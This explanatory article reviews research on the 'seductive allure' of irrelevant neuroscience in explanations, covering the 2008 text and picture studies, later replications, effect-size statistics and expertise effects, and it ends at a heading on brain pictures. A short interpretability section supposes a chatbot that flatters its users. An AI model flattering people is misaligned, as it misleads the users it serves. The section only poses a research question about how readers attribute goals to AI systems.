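# The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations: Experiments, Replications and the Case of AI Interpretability

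## What is the claim that neuroscience makes explanations seductive?

The seductive allure effect is the finding that people without specialist training rate an explanation of behaviour higher when it contains irrelevant neuroscience. For example, an explanation of why people misjudge what others know tends to satisfy readers more when it opens with a remark about brain scans and the frontal lobe, even though the remark explains nothing.

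Research on the effect began with two papers. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) added sentences about the brain to short explanations of psychological findings and reported that this made weak explanations more satisfying. In *Seeing is believing*, McCabe and Castel (2007) added pictures of the brain to short news-style articles and reported that readers thought better of the science. Most authors date *Seeing is believing* to 2008 because it appeared in print that April, after being published online in September 2007. Below, "the text claim" refers to the result about sentences and "the picture claim" to the result about pictures.

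### The setting

The worry that neuroscience makes explanations seductive predates the experiments on it. In *Proclamation 6158* (1990), President George Bush named the 1990s the Decade of the Brain at the request of Congress and listed advanced imaging devices among the reasons for hope. *Functional MRI in Radiology*, a review of the method's history, dates the first observations in humans with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to 1991 and the first convincing publication to 1992. Until then, most researchers had relied on positron emission tomography, which exposes volunteers to so much radiation that the same person cannot be followed over time.

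Beck (2010), in *The Appeal of the Brain in the Popular Press*, cites a count of fMRI stories in major newspapers and magazines that rose from two in 1994 to more than forty in 2004. Beck also explains why the images mislead. They look like photographs, but fMRI tracks the balance of oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor blood, which is only a correlate of neural activity, and software builds the image after many corrections and statistical tests. The coloured patches mark places where the signal differed between two conditions that the researchers chose to compare, so a region without colour may have been equally active in both. Press reports very often left out the comparison, and a reader could easily conclude that one task "lights up" one spot.

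Critics in psychology and neuroscience were calling brain imaging "seductive" in print by 1996. In 2006 the psychologist Paul Bloom wrote of fMRI's "seductive but deceptive grasp" on people's attention. The American public radio station KNKX quoted the phrase on its website as late as 2013, in *'Brain Porn' Not So Seductive After All?* These critics suspected that brain imaging swayed readers, and the two papers of 2008 tested that suspicion.

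### Why the two claims need separate records

The early suspicion was mostly about pictures, but the paper with "seductive" in its title, by Weisberg and colleagues, used only words. That mismatch probably explains some of the later confusion, and the two papers' similar dates and themes explain more. Both papers suggested that brain information appeals to people because they like reductive explanations, meaning explanations that refer to a more basic science. Two years later, Beck treated the two results as one and asked why "images and language that relate to the brain" are so influential. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) still puts brain explanations and brain imagery under one label, although its own experiments tested only text.

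In 2010 this did little harm, because no one had challenged either result. It matters more now that other researchers have repeated the studies. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction*, a 2017 paper, asks whether a general allure of neuroscience exists at all and relies heavily on failed attempts to reproduce the picture result. Those failures are good evidence about pictures, but they barely affect the claim about text.

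Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated both studies and found that brain pictures had little or no influence on readers, while sentences about the brain made bad explanations clearly more satisfying. They point out that the two original studies made different comparisons. Weisberg and colleagues compared explanations that mentioned the brain with explanations that did not. McCabe and Castel used articles that were already about brain research, so every reader saw the neuroscience in words, with or without a picture. The claim about pictures therefore concerns what an image adds to language about the brain, and it could add nothing even if the language itself is persuasive.

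The studies also differ in what they varied and measured. Weisberg and colleagues wrote good and bad explanations and asked how satisfying each one was. McCabe and Castel asked whether an article's scientific reasoning made sense or, in their last experiment, whether readers agreed with its conclusion, and they did not compare good and bad versions of the same article. A reader may find an explanation satisfying without accepting a contested conclusion. McCabe and Castel noted that brain information in Weisberg and colleagues' text study helped poor explanations in particular, whereas their own pictures seemed to raise ratings whether or not the article contained errors of reasoning. They suggested, calling it speculation, that sentences might act on a reader's deliberate judgment and pictures on something less conscious.

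### How a rating experiment works

Nearly all the evidence comes from one kind of experiment, in which participants read a short text and give a rating on a numerical scale. The scale ran from −3 to +3 in the original text study, and from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 4 ("strongly agree") in the picture study. The researchers prepare versions of the text that differ in one feature, assign them to participants at random or in a balanced rotation, and compare the average ratings. If the versions are otherwise alike, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from that feature.

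One example item from the text study, which Väth and colleagues reprint with slight edits, describes the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it too. The good explanation gives a mechanism, which is that people have trouble leaving their own point of view and so project their knowledge onto others. The bad explanation is circular because it only restates the finding, in this case as people making more mistakes when they judge the knowledge of others and doing much better when they judge their own.

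Each explanation also comes in a version with superfluous neuroscience, meaning brain information that adds nothing to the explanation's logic. In this item, the addition is a statement that brain scans trace the curse to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, a 2018 paper on the effect, such material is irrelevant mainly because it restates in brain terms something already contained in the description of the phenomenon. A reader who knows that the task involves judging one's own knowledge learns where in the brain some of this judging happens, but not why people get it wrong. Weisberg and colleagues checked their own judgment by giving the same materials to neuroscience experts, who found that the added neuroscience did not improve the circular explanations.

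Participants report a feeling, and the same 2018 paper notes that people's sense of having understood something often does not match the accuracy of the explanation. A higher rating therefore shows that the text pleased the reader more. Finding out whether the reader also came to believe something false requires a different measurement.

In a between-subjects design, each person sees one version of an explanation, and the researchers compare groups of people. In a within-subjects design, each person sees several versions and can compare them. Väth and colleagues used both designs. Their biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen each rated one explanation on paper, while their online participants each saw four explanations, one of every type and each about a different phenomenon. Weisberg and colleagues combined the two designs when they tested novices. Each novice rated both good and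 bad explanations, but either all of them included neuroscience or none did.

The choice of design can affect the result. A within-subjects design needs fewer people because it compares each person's ratings with one another, which removes the difference between generous and stingy raters. But participants can also notice what is changing. Michael and colleagues raise this point about an experiment in which people judged five kinds of brain image in a row. Those participants could go by which image was easiest to take in, while someone who sees only one image can't make that comparison.

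### How to read the results

A small invented example covers most of the statistics. Suppose that 80 people each rate one explanation from −3 to +3, with 20 people in each of four groups, and that the average ratings come out like this:

| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Circular explanation | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Good explanation | 0.9 | 1.0 |

A main effect is the influence of one factor averaged over the other. The two groups with neuroscience average 0.6 and the two without average 0.2, so the main effect of neuroscience is 0.4 points. The main effect of quality is larger, at 1.1 points. These readers can tell a good explanation from a circular one, even when both include neuroscience.

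An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on the other. Here neuroscience raises the rating of the circular explanation by 0.7 points and that of the good one by only 0.1. Much of the argument over the text claim is about whether there is an interaction or only a main effect. If superfluous neuroscience mainly raises the ratings of bad explanations, it hides their flaws from readers. With only a main effect, it would raise all ratings by about the same amount, and readers would still rank the explanations correctly.

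Raw points are awkward to compare across studies. A rise of 0.3 is a bigger step on a four-point scale than on a seven-point one. Researchers therefore divide the difference between two group means by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings scatter around their average. The result is Cohen's *d*, which, as the statistical primer *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* explains, allows comparison between studies that used different scales. Samples of modest size tend to exaggerate *d* a little. Hedges' *g* corrects for that with a formula that *Current Research and Statistical Practices in Sport Science* sets out, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups:

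*g* = *d* × (1 − 3 / (4(*n*₁ + *n*₂) − 9))

If the standard deviation is 1.4 points in each of the two groups that read the circular explanation, the difference of 0.7 gives *d* = 0.7 / 1.4 = 0.50. With 20 people in each group, the correction factor is 1 − 3/151, or about 0.98, so *g* is 0.49, which means the two averages are about half a standard deviation apart. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

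That figure is an estimate, and a confidence interval shows how imprecise it is. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. For the invented groups of 20, the interval around *g* runs from about −0.13 to 1.11, so the result is compatible with no effect and with a very large one. With 200 people in each group and the same averages, the interval would narrow to between 0.30 and 0.70, and zero would no longer be a plausible value. Several experiments in this literature had only a few dozen people per group, so a single positive or negative result is often weaker evidence than it first appears.

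Researchers can check a finding by replicating it. A direct replication follows the original method as closely as possible, while a conceptual replication tests the same hypothesis by another method. Michael and colleagues came close to a direct replication when they tested the effect of brain images. They reused the article from McCabe and Castel's third experiment and asked the same question about its conclusion. Väth and colleagues describe their online study as conceptual. They edited the explanations, offered them in German as well as English, and recruited people at six levels of expertise to test all the factors in one analysis.

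*An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research*, which describes a large replication project in another field, explains the limit of direct replication. A successful replication shows that other researchers can obtain the result, but it does not confirm the original interpretation, because it will probably repeat any hidden flaw in the design. For example, if the explanations with neuroscience are also longer, a faithful replication will reproduce the difference in length along with the difference in ratings, so researchers must change the design to separate the effect of neuroscience from the effect of length.

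### The same question about AI systems

Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of a trained AI model and not only its outputs, now yields findings that resemble brain findings in form. An internal finding is a result about what happens inside the model, such as a pattern of activity linked to a concept. Goal attribution is a person's judgment that a system has aims, wants or intentions, and how strong they are. Suppose researchers report that a particular pattern of internal activity accompanies a chatbot's flattery. One reader may attribute fewer goals to the system than before, because what looked like a wish to please now looks like arithmetic. Another may attribute more, reasoning that scientists have found the wish inside the machine, so it must be real. The same reasoning lies behind a newspaper line that Beck quotes, "Chocoholics really do have chocolate on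 the brain." The 2008 experiments cannot show which reaction to expect, because participants judged explanations and articles, and nobody asked them what the thing under study wanted.

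## What did the original experiments with brain sentences find?

Weisberg and colleagues (2008) found that adding one irrelevant sentence about the brain raised novices' ratings of circular explanations by almost one point on a seven-point scale but hardly changed their ratings of good explanations. The sentence also swayed students in a cognitive neuroscience course. It did not reliably change experts' ratings of circular explanations, and it lowered their ratings of good ones.

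Deena Skolnick Weisberg was a doctoral student in psychology at Yale at the time. She kept seeing brain studies in the news and often found their explanations unconvincing, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *If it sounds like neuroscience, it must be true*. She wondered whether information about the brain could be persuasive enough to make the public worse at judging research.

### The "curse of knowledge" item

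The team wrote 18 items, each describing a well-established psychological finding and then explaining it. The first concerns the curse of knowledge. In the study it describes, researchers drew up a list of facts that about half of people knew. Participants said which facts they knew and then estimated what percentage of other people knew them. For example, someone who knew that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might say that 80% of people know it, when only 50% do.

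The description stayed the same for everyone, but the explanation came in four versions, which run roughly as follows:

| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | The curse happens because people find it hard to take someone else's point of view. They wrongly project their own knowledge onto others. | Brain scans indicate that the curse happens because of frontal lobe circuitry, which plays a known part in self-knowledge. People find it hard to take someone else's point of view and wrongly project their own knowledge onto others. |
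| Circular explanation | The curse happens because people make more mistakes about what others know. They judge their own knowledge much better. | Brain scans indicate that the curse happens because of frontal lobe circuitry, which plays a known part in self-knowledge. People make more mistakes about what others know. They judge their own knowledge much better. |

The other items cover topics such as infants' arithmetic, mental rotation and religious beliefs. *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues, 2015) includes the full text of an adapted version of one item. In it, people watch a rapid series of pictures. Half of them press a button when they see a face, and the other half when they see a place. The pattern of response times differs between faces and places. The circular explanation is that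 people's responses depended on whether they saw a face or a place.

### Keeping the brain sentence irrelevant

The experiment works only if the added sentence explains nothing. To ensure this, Weisberg and colleagues named a brain area that earlier research had linked to the kind of task in question, used almost the same sentence in the good and circular versions, and left the logic of the explanation unchanged.

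The sentence names a familiar brain area, so it doesn't report a discovery. The curse of knowledge task requires people to think about what they know, so anyone would expect activity in circuitry for self-knowledge. The lightly edited sentences that Fernandez-Duque and colleagues list for all 18 topics follow the same pattern. For instance, the brain's primary visual area becomes active in a visual task, and its language areas become active when people label objects.

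The good and circular explanations get the same neuroscience sentence, so if it helps the circular ones more, the reason can't be that they received better neuroscience. The sentence also leaves the logic unchanged, so it neither fixes a circular explanation nor removes the mechanism from a good one.

However, some of the sentences are emptier than others. The one for spatial memory says that memory centres in the medial temporal lobe change in specific ways as people get older, which a reader could reasonably take as part of the reason why memory changes with age. In *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, Weisberg and two co-authors acknowledge the general objection that the added information might really have improved the explanations in some way. They reply that experts had judged the information to explain nothing.

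### What novices, students and experts did

The 81 novices and the 48 experts each rated both good and circular explanations, either always with the brain sentence or always without it. These were the average ratings on the scale from −3 to +3:

| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, circular explanations | −0.73 | 0.16 | +0.89 |
| Novices, good explanations | 0.86 | 0.90 | +0.04 |
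| Experts, good explanations | 0.41 | −0.22 | −0.63 |
| Experts, circular explanations | | | no reliable change |

Averaged over both kinds of explanation, the neuroscience sentence raised novices' ratings by about 0.47 points, but nearly all of the rise came from the circular explanations. This interaction was the paper's main evidence. Novices rated good explanations 1.59 points above circular ones without neuroscience, and the gap shrank to 0.74 points with it. Good explanations also had room to rise, since their rating of 0.86 was far below the top of the scale.

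The brain sentence probably made circularity harder to notice. A novice who read only that people misjudge others' knowledge because they make mistakes about it could see that something was missing. Mentioning frontal lobe circuitry seemed to fill that gap. A good explanation has no such gap for the sentence to hide.

Novices could still tell good explanations from circular ones. Even with neuroscience, circular explanations had an average rating of 0.16, well below the 0.86 for good explanations without it. The averages support the claim that circularity lowered ratings less when an explanation included neuroscience. The pseudonymous blogger Neuroskeptic went further than the averages support in *Critiquing a Classic*, a largely admiring review of the paper, by writing that the neuroscience "blinded" people to the flaw.

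Neuroskeptic also asked whether a rise of about one point is a lot, given that all the averages lay between −1 and +1. The answer depends on how widely ratings usually vary. When Michael and colleagues later repeated the comparison for circular explanations, the standard deviation within each group was close to 1 point, which would make a rise of 0.89 a large effect. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) found a wider spread, about 1.8 points, in the experiment on explanation length in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, probably because they used single ratings rather than each person's average. With that spread, the rise is about half a standard deviation, a medium effect.

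The second experiment tested 22 students before and after a course in cognitive neuroscience. Because the group was so small, the researchers showed each student explanations both with and without the brain sentence. The sentence swayed the students both times and, as with the novices, it helped circular explanations most. The course apparently didn't reliably protect them from its influence. This is a little discouraging for Weisberg's proposal in the Yale Alumni Magazine to teach people how to read popular reports of science better, although a neuroscience course doesn't necessarily teach that skill. The experiment had no comparison group that skipped the course, so it can't rule out a modest benefit that was cancelled by some other change between the two sessions.

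### Why the experts matter

The team also used the experts' ratings to check the materials. Adding the brain sentences lowered the experts' ratings of good explanations from slightly positive to slightly negative, and did not reliably change their ratings of circular ones. If the sentences had contained useful information the team had overlooked, experts would have been the most likely to recognise it, and their ratings should have risen. It is therefore hard to argue that novices were responding sensibly to real information.

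The ratings don't show why experts marked the good explanations down. They may have disliked seeing a sound psychological account mixed with an irrelevant claim about brain circuitry, or objected to the claim itself. Even without neuroscience, they rated the good explanations only 0.41, about half the novices' rating, which suggests they were stricter in general.

Neuroskeptic points out that the experts' average age was 27, so many of them were probably still early in their careers. The novices and the students both averaged about 20. The paper doesn't make clear how the team recruited the novices, and the groups may have differed in education, intelligence or beliefs as well as in knowledge of neuroscience. Because the researchers could randomly assign people to read the brain sentence but not to be experts, the evidence that the sentence changes ratings is stronger than the evidence that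 expertise prevents this.

### How precise are the results?

All three groups were small. Splitting 81 novices between two conditions leaves about 40 in each. If their ratings had a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% confidence interval around the rise of 0.89 would run from about 0.45 to 1.33. That range is well above zero, but the true effect could be anywhere from about half to one and a half times the reported size.

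The expert result is less certain because each condition had only about 24 people. On the same assumption, the interval around the fall of 0.63 would run from about 0.05 to 1.21, barely excluding zero. The lack of a reliable change in ratings of circular explanations is also weak evidence that experts are immune to the effect, because a rise of half a point could easily go undetected in a group this small. The data do count against a rise among experts as large as the one among novices.

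### A problem in the wording

Fernandez-Duque and colleagues noticed that the brain sentence changed the grammar of the explanation around it. In the circular version without neuroscience, the restatement comes directly after "because", where readers expect a reason, so they can easily see that it explains nothing. In the version with neuroscience, "because" introduces the frontal lobe circuitry, and the restatement follows in its own sentence, where readers can mistake it for further description. The added material also separates the finding from its explanation. Either change could have hidden the circularity, whatever the added sentence was about.

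This is a serious objection to the interaction, because it offers another reason why circular explanations may have gained so much. In the good explanations with neuroscience, "because" no longer introduces the real mechanism either, and the text attributes the curse to brain circuitry. That might have lowered the ratings of good explanations enough to cancel a small rise they would otherwise have had. It might also explain part of the experts' displeasure. The 2008 data cannot settle either point, since every explanation with neuroscience had the altered structure. When Fernandez-Duque and colleagues moved the brain sentence to the end, good explanations gained from it as well.

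The basic result holds despite the objection. Novices rated circular explanations higher when the neuroscience sentence was added, though it gave them no good reason to. But the conclusion that neuroscience helps only bad explanations depends on the particular way the sentence was inserted.

### Eighteen items from one team

The result is an average over 18 items, all chosen and written by one team. Whether it extends to other explanations depends on how typical those items are. Weisberg and colleagues reported that participants responded to the items fairly consistently, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.79. This statistic approaches 1 as responses to the items become more closely correlated.

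Later work with the same materials found more variety. In the online experiment by Väth and colleagues, ratings depended about as much on which finding a person read about as on whether the explanation was good or circular. For their 2015 experiment on length, Weisberg and colleagues kept only four of the 18 findings, choosing ones for which a pilot group had consistently rated the circular explanation below the good one. Even among those four, the effect of neuroscience ranged from a clear rise in ratings to a slight fall that could have been due to chance.

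The curse of knowledge item was not among the four. When Väth and colleagues gave it to their 887 students in Göttingen, the brain sentence barely raised the rating of the circular explanation, from −0.04 to 0.07 on a scale from −2 to +2. The item shows how the materials work, but it may be a poor example of the effect.

### What participants heard and what they rated

Participants read in the instructions that the findings came from solid research. This suited the experiment because it directed attention to the explanations rather than to doubts about the facts. Newspaper readers have no such guarantee, and a sceptical reader may question the finding first. A participant who trusts the finding may also extend some of that trust to the sentence about brain scans that follows it.

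The version of the instructions that Fernandez-Duque and colleagues used also told participants that some explanations were better than others because they were more logically sound. This warning should make readers more alert to circularity than usual, so the experiment may understate how often people miss it in ordinary reading. The two features would bias the results in opposite directions, and we can't tell from the 2008 design which has the larger effect.

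The researchers measured only satisfaction, but the study was soon misreported. The Yale Alumni Magazine wrote that people found the bad explanations "far more believable" with neuroscience, although nobody had asked them what they believed. Novices gave circular explanations with neuroscience an average rating of 0.16, barely above the neutral midpoint. Adding neuroscience had moved them from mild dissatisfaction to near indifference.

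### Was it neuroscience in particular?

The experiments didn't test whether the effect in the paper's title is specific to neuroscience, because no participants read an irrelevant sentence from genetics, economics or another part of psychology. The explanations with neuroscience were also longer and more technical than those without, and either difference might have made them more satisfying to readers.

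Weisberg and colleagues wrote in their discussion that their results were "not necessarily limited to neuroscience or even to psychology" and that people might be responding to some more general property of the added information. They focused on neuroscience because of its standing at the time in both psychological research and the popular press.

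## Has the effect of brain sentences held up when repeated?

The main result has held up, but the effect is less than half its original size. When other teams repeated the 2008 text study, readers without specialist training again rated circular explanations higher when they included a brain sentence. The replications gave less support to the claim that the sentence helps circular explanations much more than good ones.

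| Result in 2008 | What later studies found | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The brain sentence raises lay readers' ratings of circular explanations | Michael and colleagues: a rise in all five experiments, statistically significant in four. Väth and colleagues: a rise among less expert readers online | Replicated, but smaller |
| Readers rate good explanations above circular ones | Väth and colleagues: true in the classroom and online | Replicated |
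| The sentence does not raise experts' ratings | Väth and colleagues: true online, but experts marked down circular explanations, which they had not clearly done in 2008 | Partly replicated |
| The sentence helps circular explanations more than good ones | Väth and colleagues: no reliable interaction online | Not replicated |

### Five experiments with circular explanations

Michael and colleagues tried ten times to reproduce the effect of brain pictures and found almost none. This puzzled them, so they turned to the text study. One possible explanation was that the public had grown more sceptical about neuroscience since 2008, in which case brain sentences should have lost their influence too.

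Michael and colleagues ran five experiments with a total of 797 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. They tested only circular explanations. One group read the explanations with neuroscience and the other read them without it, and both groups rated them on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | People | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience | Difference | 95% interval |
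|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121 | 4.20 | 4.36 | 0.16 | −0.18 to 0.50 |
| 2 | 148 | 4.08 | 4.40 | 0.32 | 0.00 to 0.64 |
| 3 | 157 | 4.17 | 4.50 | 0.33 | 0.02 to 0.63 |
| 4 | 152 | 4.16 | 4.61 | 0.45 | 0.14 to 0.76 |
| 5 | 219 | 4.18 | 4.58 | 0.40 | 0.12 to 0.68 |

Pooling these with the original result gave a rise of 0.40 points, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.57. General scepticism about neuroscience therefore can't explain why the pictures failed.

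The original study raises that average. Without it, the average rise across the five new experiments, weighted by their precision, is about 0.34 points, or a third of a standard deviation, compared with 0.89 points in 2008. Effects often shrink when studies are repeated. Boyce, Mathur and Frank (2023), in *Eleven years of student replication projects*, analysed 176 replications by graduate students at Stanford. Where they could compare effect sizes, the median was 0.61 standard deviations in the original studies and 0.28 in the replications.

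The non-significant result in the first experiment is little reason to doubt the effect, because if the true rise is 0.34 points, an experiment with 60 people per group will reach statistical significance only about half the time.

The effect may have shrunk partly because people rated the circular explanations without neuroscience more favorably. In 2008, novices rated them −0.73 on average, well below the neutral midpoint. The Mechanical Turk participants rated them about 4.2, slightly above the midpoint if the scale ran from 1 to 7. These participants saw no good explanations for comparison, which may have made them more lenient, and a brain sentence has less room to raise a rating that is already higher.

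These experiments couldn't test whether good explanations gain less, because they didn't include any good explanations. They also all recruited participants through the same online marketplace. In 2015, Weisberg and colleagues cited three further studies that confirmed the effect. One, by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, reused the 2008 materials. The other two, by Rhodes, Shah and a co-author, used mock news articles about psychological research, with or without irrelevant neuroscience. The effect is therefore not confined to the 18 items that Weisberg's team wrote.

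### The classroom experiment in Göttingen

A classroom experiment produced a different pattern. Julia Fischer, last author of the paper by Väth and colleagues, has run it every year since 2008 in a compulsory lecture on good scientific practice. She tells the students that they will learn how the curse of knowledge can affect communication. Each student rates one of the four versions of that item, from −2 to +2, without consulting anyone. The class then compares its averages with the original results.

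The published data cover 887 students from 2008 to 2022, without the two pandemic years in which the lecture moved online:

| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.83 | 0.28 | −0.55 |
| Circular explanation | −0.04 | 0.07 | +0.11 |

The brain sentence barely raised ratings of the circular explanation and clearly lowered ratings of the good one. The students responded more like the experts of 2008 than like the novices. The students were studying biology or biochemistry, so they may have been harder to impress than most people.

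The altered grammar that Fernandez-Duque and colleagues criticised in the 2008 materials may also have contributed, because a student could reasonably object that the good explanation with neuroscience names the wrong cause.

### Why single classes gave conflicting patterns

The results varied a lot from year to year. Väth and colleagues give the classes of 2014 (62 students) and 2019 (48 students) as examples. They report that a stable pattern emerged only after about 400 students. They attribute the variation mainly to chance because they saw no systematic change over the years.

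A rough calculation supports them. A class of 48 has 12 students for each version of the explanation. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, which is plausible on a scale from −2 to +2, the difference between two groups of 12 has a margin of error of about one point either way. The brain sentence lowered ratings of the good explanation by 0.55 points, a little over half that margin. Even if that fall is real, about one class in eight would show a rise instead. For the circular explanation, where the overall change was 0.11 points, about two classes in five would show a change in the opposite direction.

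With 400 students, the margin shrinks to about a third of a point, and with all 887 it is just over a fifth of a point. A lecturer who ran the experiment once could have reported, by chance, that neuroscience helps good explanations, harms them or makes no difference. Chance could have similarly affected the results from the small groups of experts and students in the original study.

### The online study

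The classroom results led the team to run a broader test online. They preregistered it, meaning they published their plan before collecting the data. They expected readers to prefer good explanations to circular ones, and experts to do so more strongly. They also expected the brain sentence to matter less as expertise increased. Together, these predictions implied a three-way interaction between explanation quality, neuroscience and expertise.

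Väth and colleagues recruited people through social media, email and websites. They had planned for 1,000 participants but ran out of time at 584, of whom 430 gave at least one usable rating. Those 430 people gave 1,624 ratings on a scale from −3 to +3.

Good explanations received an average rating of 0.89 and circular ones 0.20. That gap of 0.69 points is smaller than the 1.16 points that Väth and colleagues calculate for the original study, almost entirely because the online readers rated circular explanations higher than the original participants did. Greater expertise did not reliably widen the gap. Some academics with years of experience in neuroscience or a related field gave circular explanations two or three points out of three.

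The effect of the brain sentence on ratings fell as expertise increased (*p* < 0.001), from positive among people with little expertise to negative among neuroscientists. But the predicted three-way interaction did not appear, and neither did the two-way interaction between neuroscience and explanation quality, which had been the main evidence in 2008.

The online study's failure to find an interaction is somewhat informative, even though its sample was less than half the planned size. In 2008 the brain sentence raised novices' ratings of circular explanations by 0.85 points more than their ratings of good ones, and the experts' averages differed in the same direction. The online study had about 400 ratings for each type of explanation. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, as in the 2015 experiment on explanation length, the margin of error on such a difference is at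 least 0.35 points. The study would probably have detected a difference as large as the one in 2008, but it could easily have missed one of 0.2 or 0.3 points.

After preregistering the study, the team also moved the neuroscience into a separate sentence so that the wording of the explanation would stay the same. If the original interaction arose partly because the brain sentence disrupted the surrounding explanation, this edit should have weakened the interaction. The edit didn't fully succeed, since "because" still introduces the brain circuitry in the curse of knowledge item. The two studies also differed in language, statistical method and the number of explanations each person rated, so the edit is only one possible reason for the different result.

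### At what level of expertise does the effect disappear?

The team's final statistical model makes it possible to estimate where the brain sentence stops helping. The model treats expertise as a number from 0 to 5, with an average of 2.223 and a standard deviation of 1.454 in this sample. At average expertise, the fitted effect of neuroscience is 0.326, and it falls by 0.446 for each standard deviation of additional expertise:

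effect = 0.326 − 0.446 × (level − 2.223) / 1.454

The effect is in log odds, not in points on the rating scale. To interpret it, pick any point on the scale and consider the odds that a rating falls above it. An effect of 0.7 roughly doubles those odds, and an effect of zero leaves them unchanged. The formula gives these values:

| Level | Expertise | People | Fitted effect | Odds multiplied by |
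|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No high school diploma | 37 | 1.01 | 2.7 |
| 1 | High school diploma | 124 | 0.70 | 2.0 |
| 2 | General university degree | 112 | 0.39 | 1.5 |
| 3 | Degree in natural sciences | 73 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| 4 | PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | −0.22 | 0.8 |
| 5 | Postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 51 | −0.53 | 0.6 |

The effect reaches zero at an expertise level of about 3.3, between a science degree and a doctorate in neuroscience. This level is 0.326 / 0.446 = 0.73 standard deviations above average (2.223 + 0.73 × 1.454).

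In the same model, an English-speaking reader with a high school diploma has about a 56% chance of rating a typical circular explanation above zero without the brain sentence and a 72% chance with it. For a professor of neuroscience, adding the sentence lowers the chance from 43% to 31%.

Allowing for the uncertainty in both estimates, the crossing point could lie anywhere from about level 2.5 to level 4. The model also gives each one-level increase the same effect, although finishing school and earning a doctorate in neuroscience are very different steps. The lower levels mostly record general education and the upper ones knowledge of the brain, so the study can't show which of the two protects readers.

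A note under the paper's results table also appears to be wrong. It gives "present" as the reference level for neuroscience. If that were right, 0.326 would be the effect of leaving the brain sentence out, and every sign in the calculation would flip. Neuroscience would then make explanations less appealing to novices and more appealing to professors. The abstract, results and discussion all describe the opposite, so the reference level was probably "absent".

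### Differences between items

People rated some of the 18 findings much higher than others, whichever explanation they read. Väth and colleagues estimated how far each finding's ratings lay above or below the average, in log odds. The estimates ranged from −0.91 to 0.84, with a standard deviation of 0.55. The difference between good and circular explanations was about 0.7 on the same scale. Under their model, the circular explanation of the highest-rated finding should therefore get higher ratings than the good explanation of the lowest-rated one.

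This is a serious problem for any study that compares explanations of different findings without balancing the findings across conditions. Väth and colleagues did balance them. A study that uses a single item avoids the problem, because a popular topic raises the ratings of all four versions equally and doesn't change the differences between them. But its results may not apply to other items, because the brain sentence may have a larger effect in some items than in others.

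The curse of knowledge item seems to be an example. The model predicts that, across all items, a brain sentence modestly raises the ratings of people at level 2, who are roughly comparable to the Göttingen students. In the classroom, however, it lowered the rating of this item's good explanation by more than half a point. The online data for the item look similar. Among participants at levels 2 to 4, the good explanation averaged 1.56 without neuroscience and 1.00 with it, while the circular one averaged −0.33 and −0.40. (The paper labels these as the classroom figures, but they don't match the classroom results it gives elsewhere, so the labels appear to have been swapped.) Each average is based on at most 32 ratings, but their agreement with the classroom results suggests that the item itself is unusual, not just the students.

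The classroom experiment therefore measures the effect fairly precisely for one item. Another 887 students would make that measurement more precise but reveal nothing about the other 17 items. Anyone who relied on this item alone would conclude that superfluous neuroscience backfires.

Studies built on one item also seem to replicate less often. In the Stanford projects, Boyce and colleagues scored each replication from 0 (failure) to 1 (success). Studies with a single item per condition averaged 0.36, and those with several averaged 0.59. The features of the studies were strongly correlated, so the single item may not be the cause. The gap is still a reason to put more trust in results based on many items.

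### Failed replications

Some reported failures to repeat the effect come from studies that did not test text. *Socio-cognitive biases are associated to belief in neuromyths and cognitive enhancement* (2019), a preregistered study, found no clear effect of neuroscience on the credibility of explanations. But it varied whether brain pictures were present, so its result is evidence about the effect of pictures, not sentences.

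The failed replications that involve text mostly concern a broader claim. In 2016, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor reported that people prefer reductive explanations across the sciences, even when the added information is irrelevant. The effect of brain sentences in psychology would then be only one case of a general preference.

One of the Stanford students tried to replicate that study and found no significant effect of the added information (*p* = .376), according to FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. The student also found no significant difference between good and bad explanations (*p* = .062), although that difference had been particularly strong in the original. An experiment that didn't detect such a large effect was probably not sensitive enough to detect a small one, so its result is only weak evidence against an effect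 of the added information.

*Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues, 2025) poses a more serious challenge. Its three preregistered online experiments did not reproduce the effect, although their materials and procedures were similar, and in some cases identical, to those of the original study. *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes* (Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues, 2023), a conference abstract on what appears to be the same work, also reports that it made no difference whether the topic was politically charged or whether participants were liberal or conservative.

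These results weaken the broader claim more than the narrower one about neuroscience. Brain sentences could still appeal to readers for reasons other than a liking for basic science, such as the prestige of brain research. But three failed replications using nearly the original method are also a reason to suspect that irrelevant scientific text may have smaller effects than the early papers suggested.

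Wilson and colleagues also raise the possibility that such effects are changing over time. There is little evidence on this for brain sentences. Michael and colleagues still found the effect a few years after the original study, and the online study by Väth and colleagues, published in December 2024, found it among less expert readers. The Göttingen classroom data cover the longest period and show no trend, but the one item used there barely showed the effect to begin with, so a decline would have been hard to detect.

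## Do brain pictures persuade?

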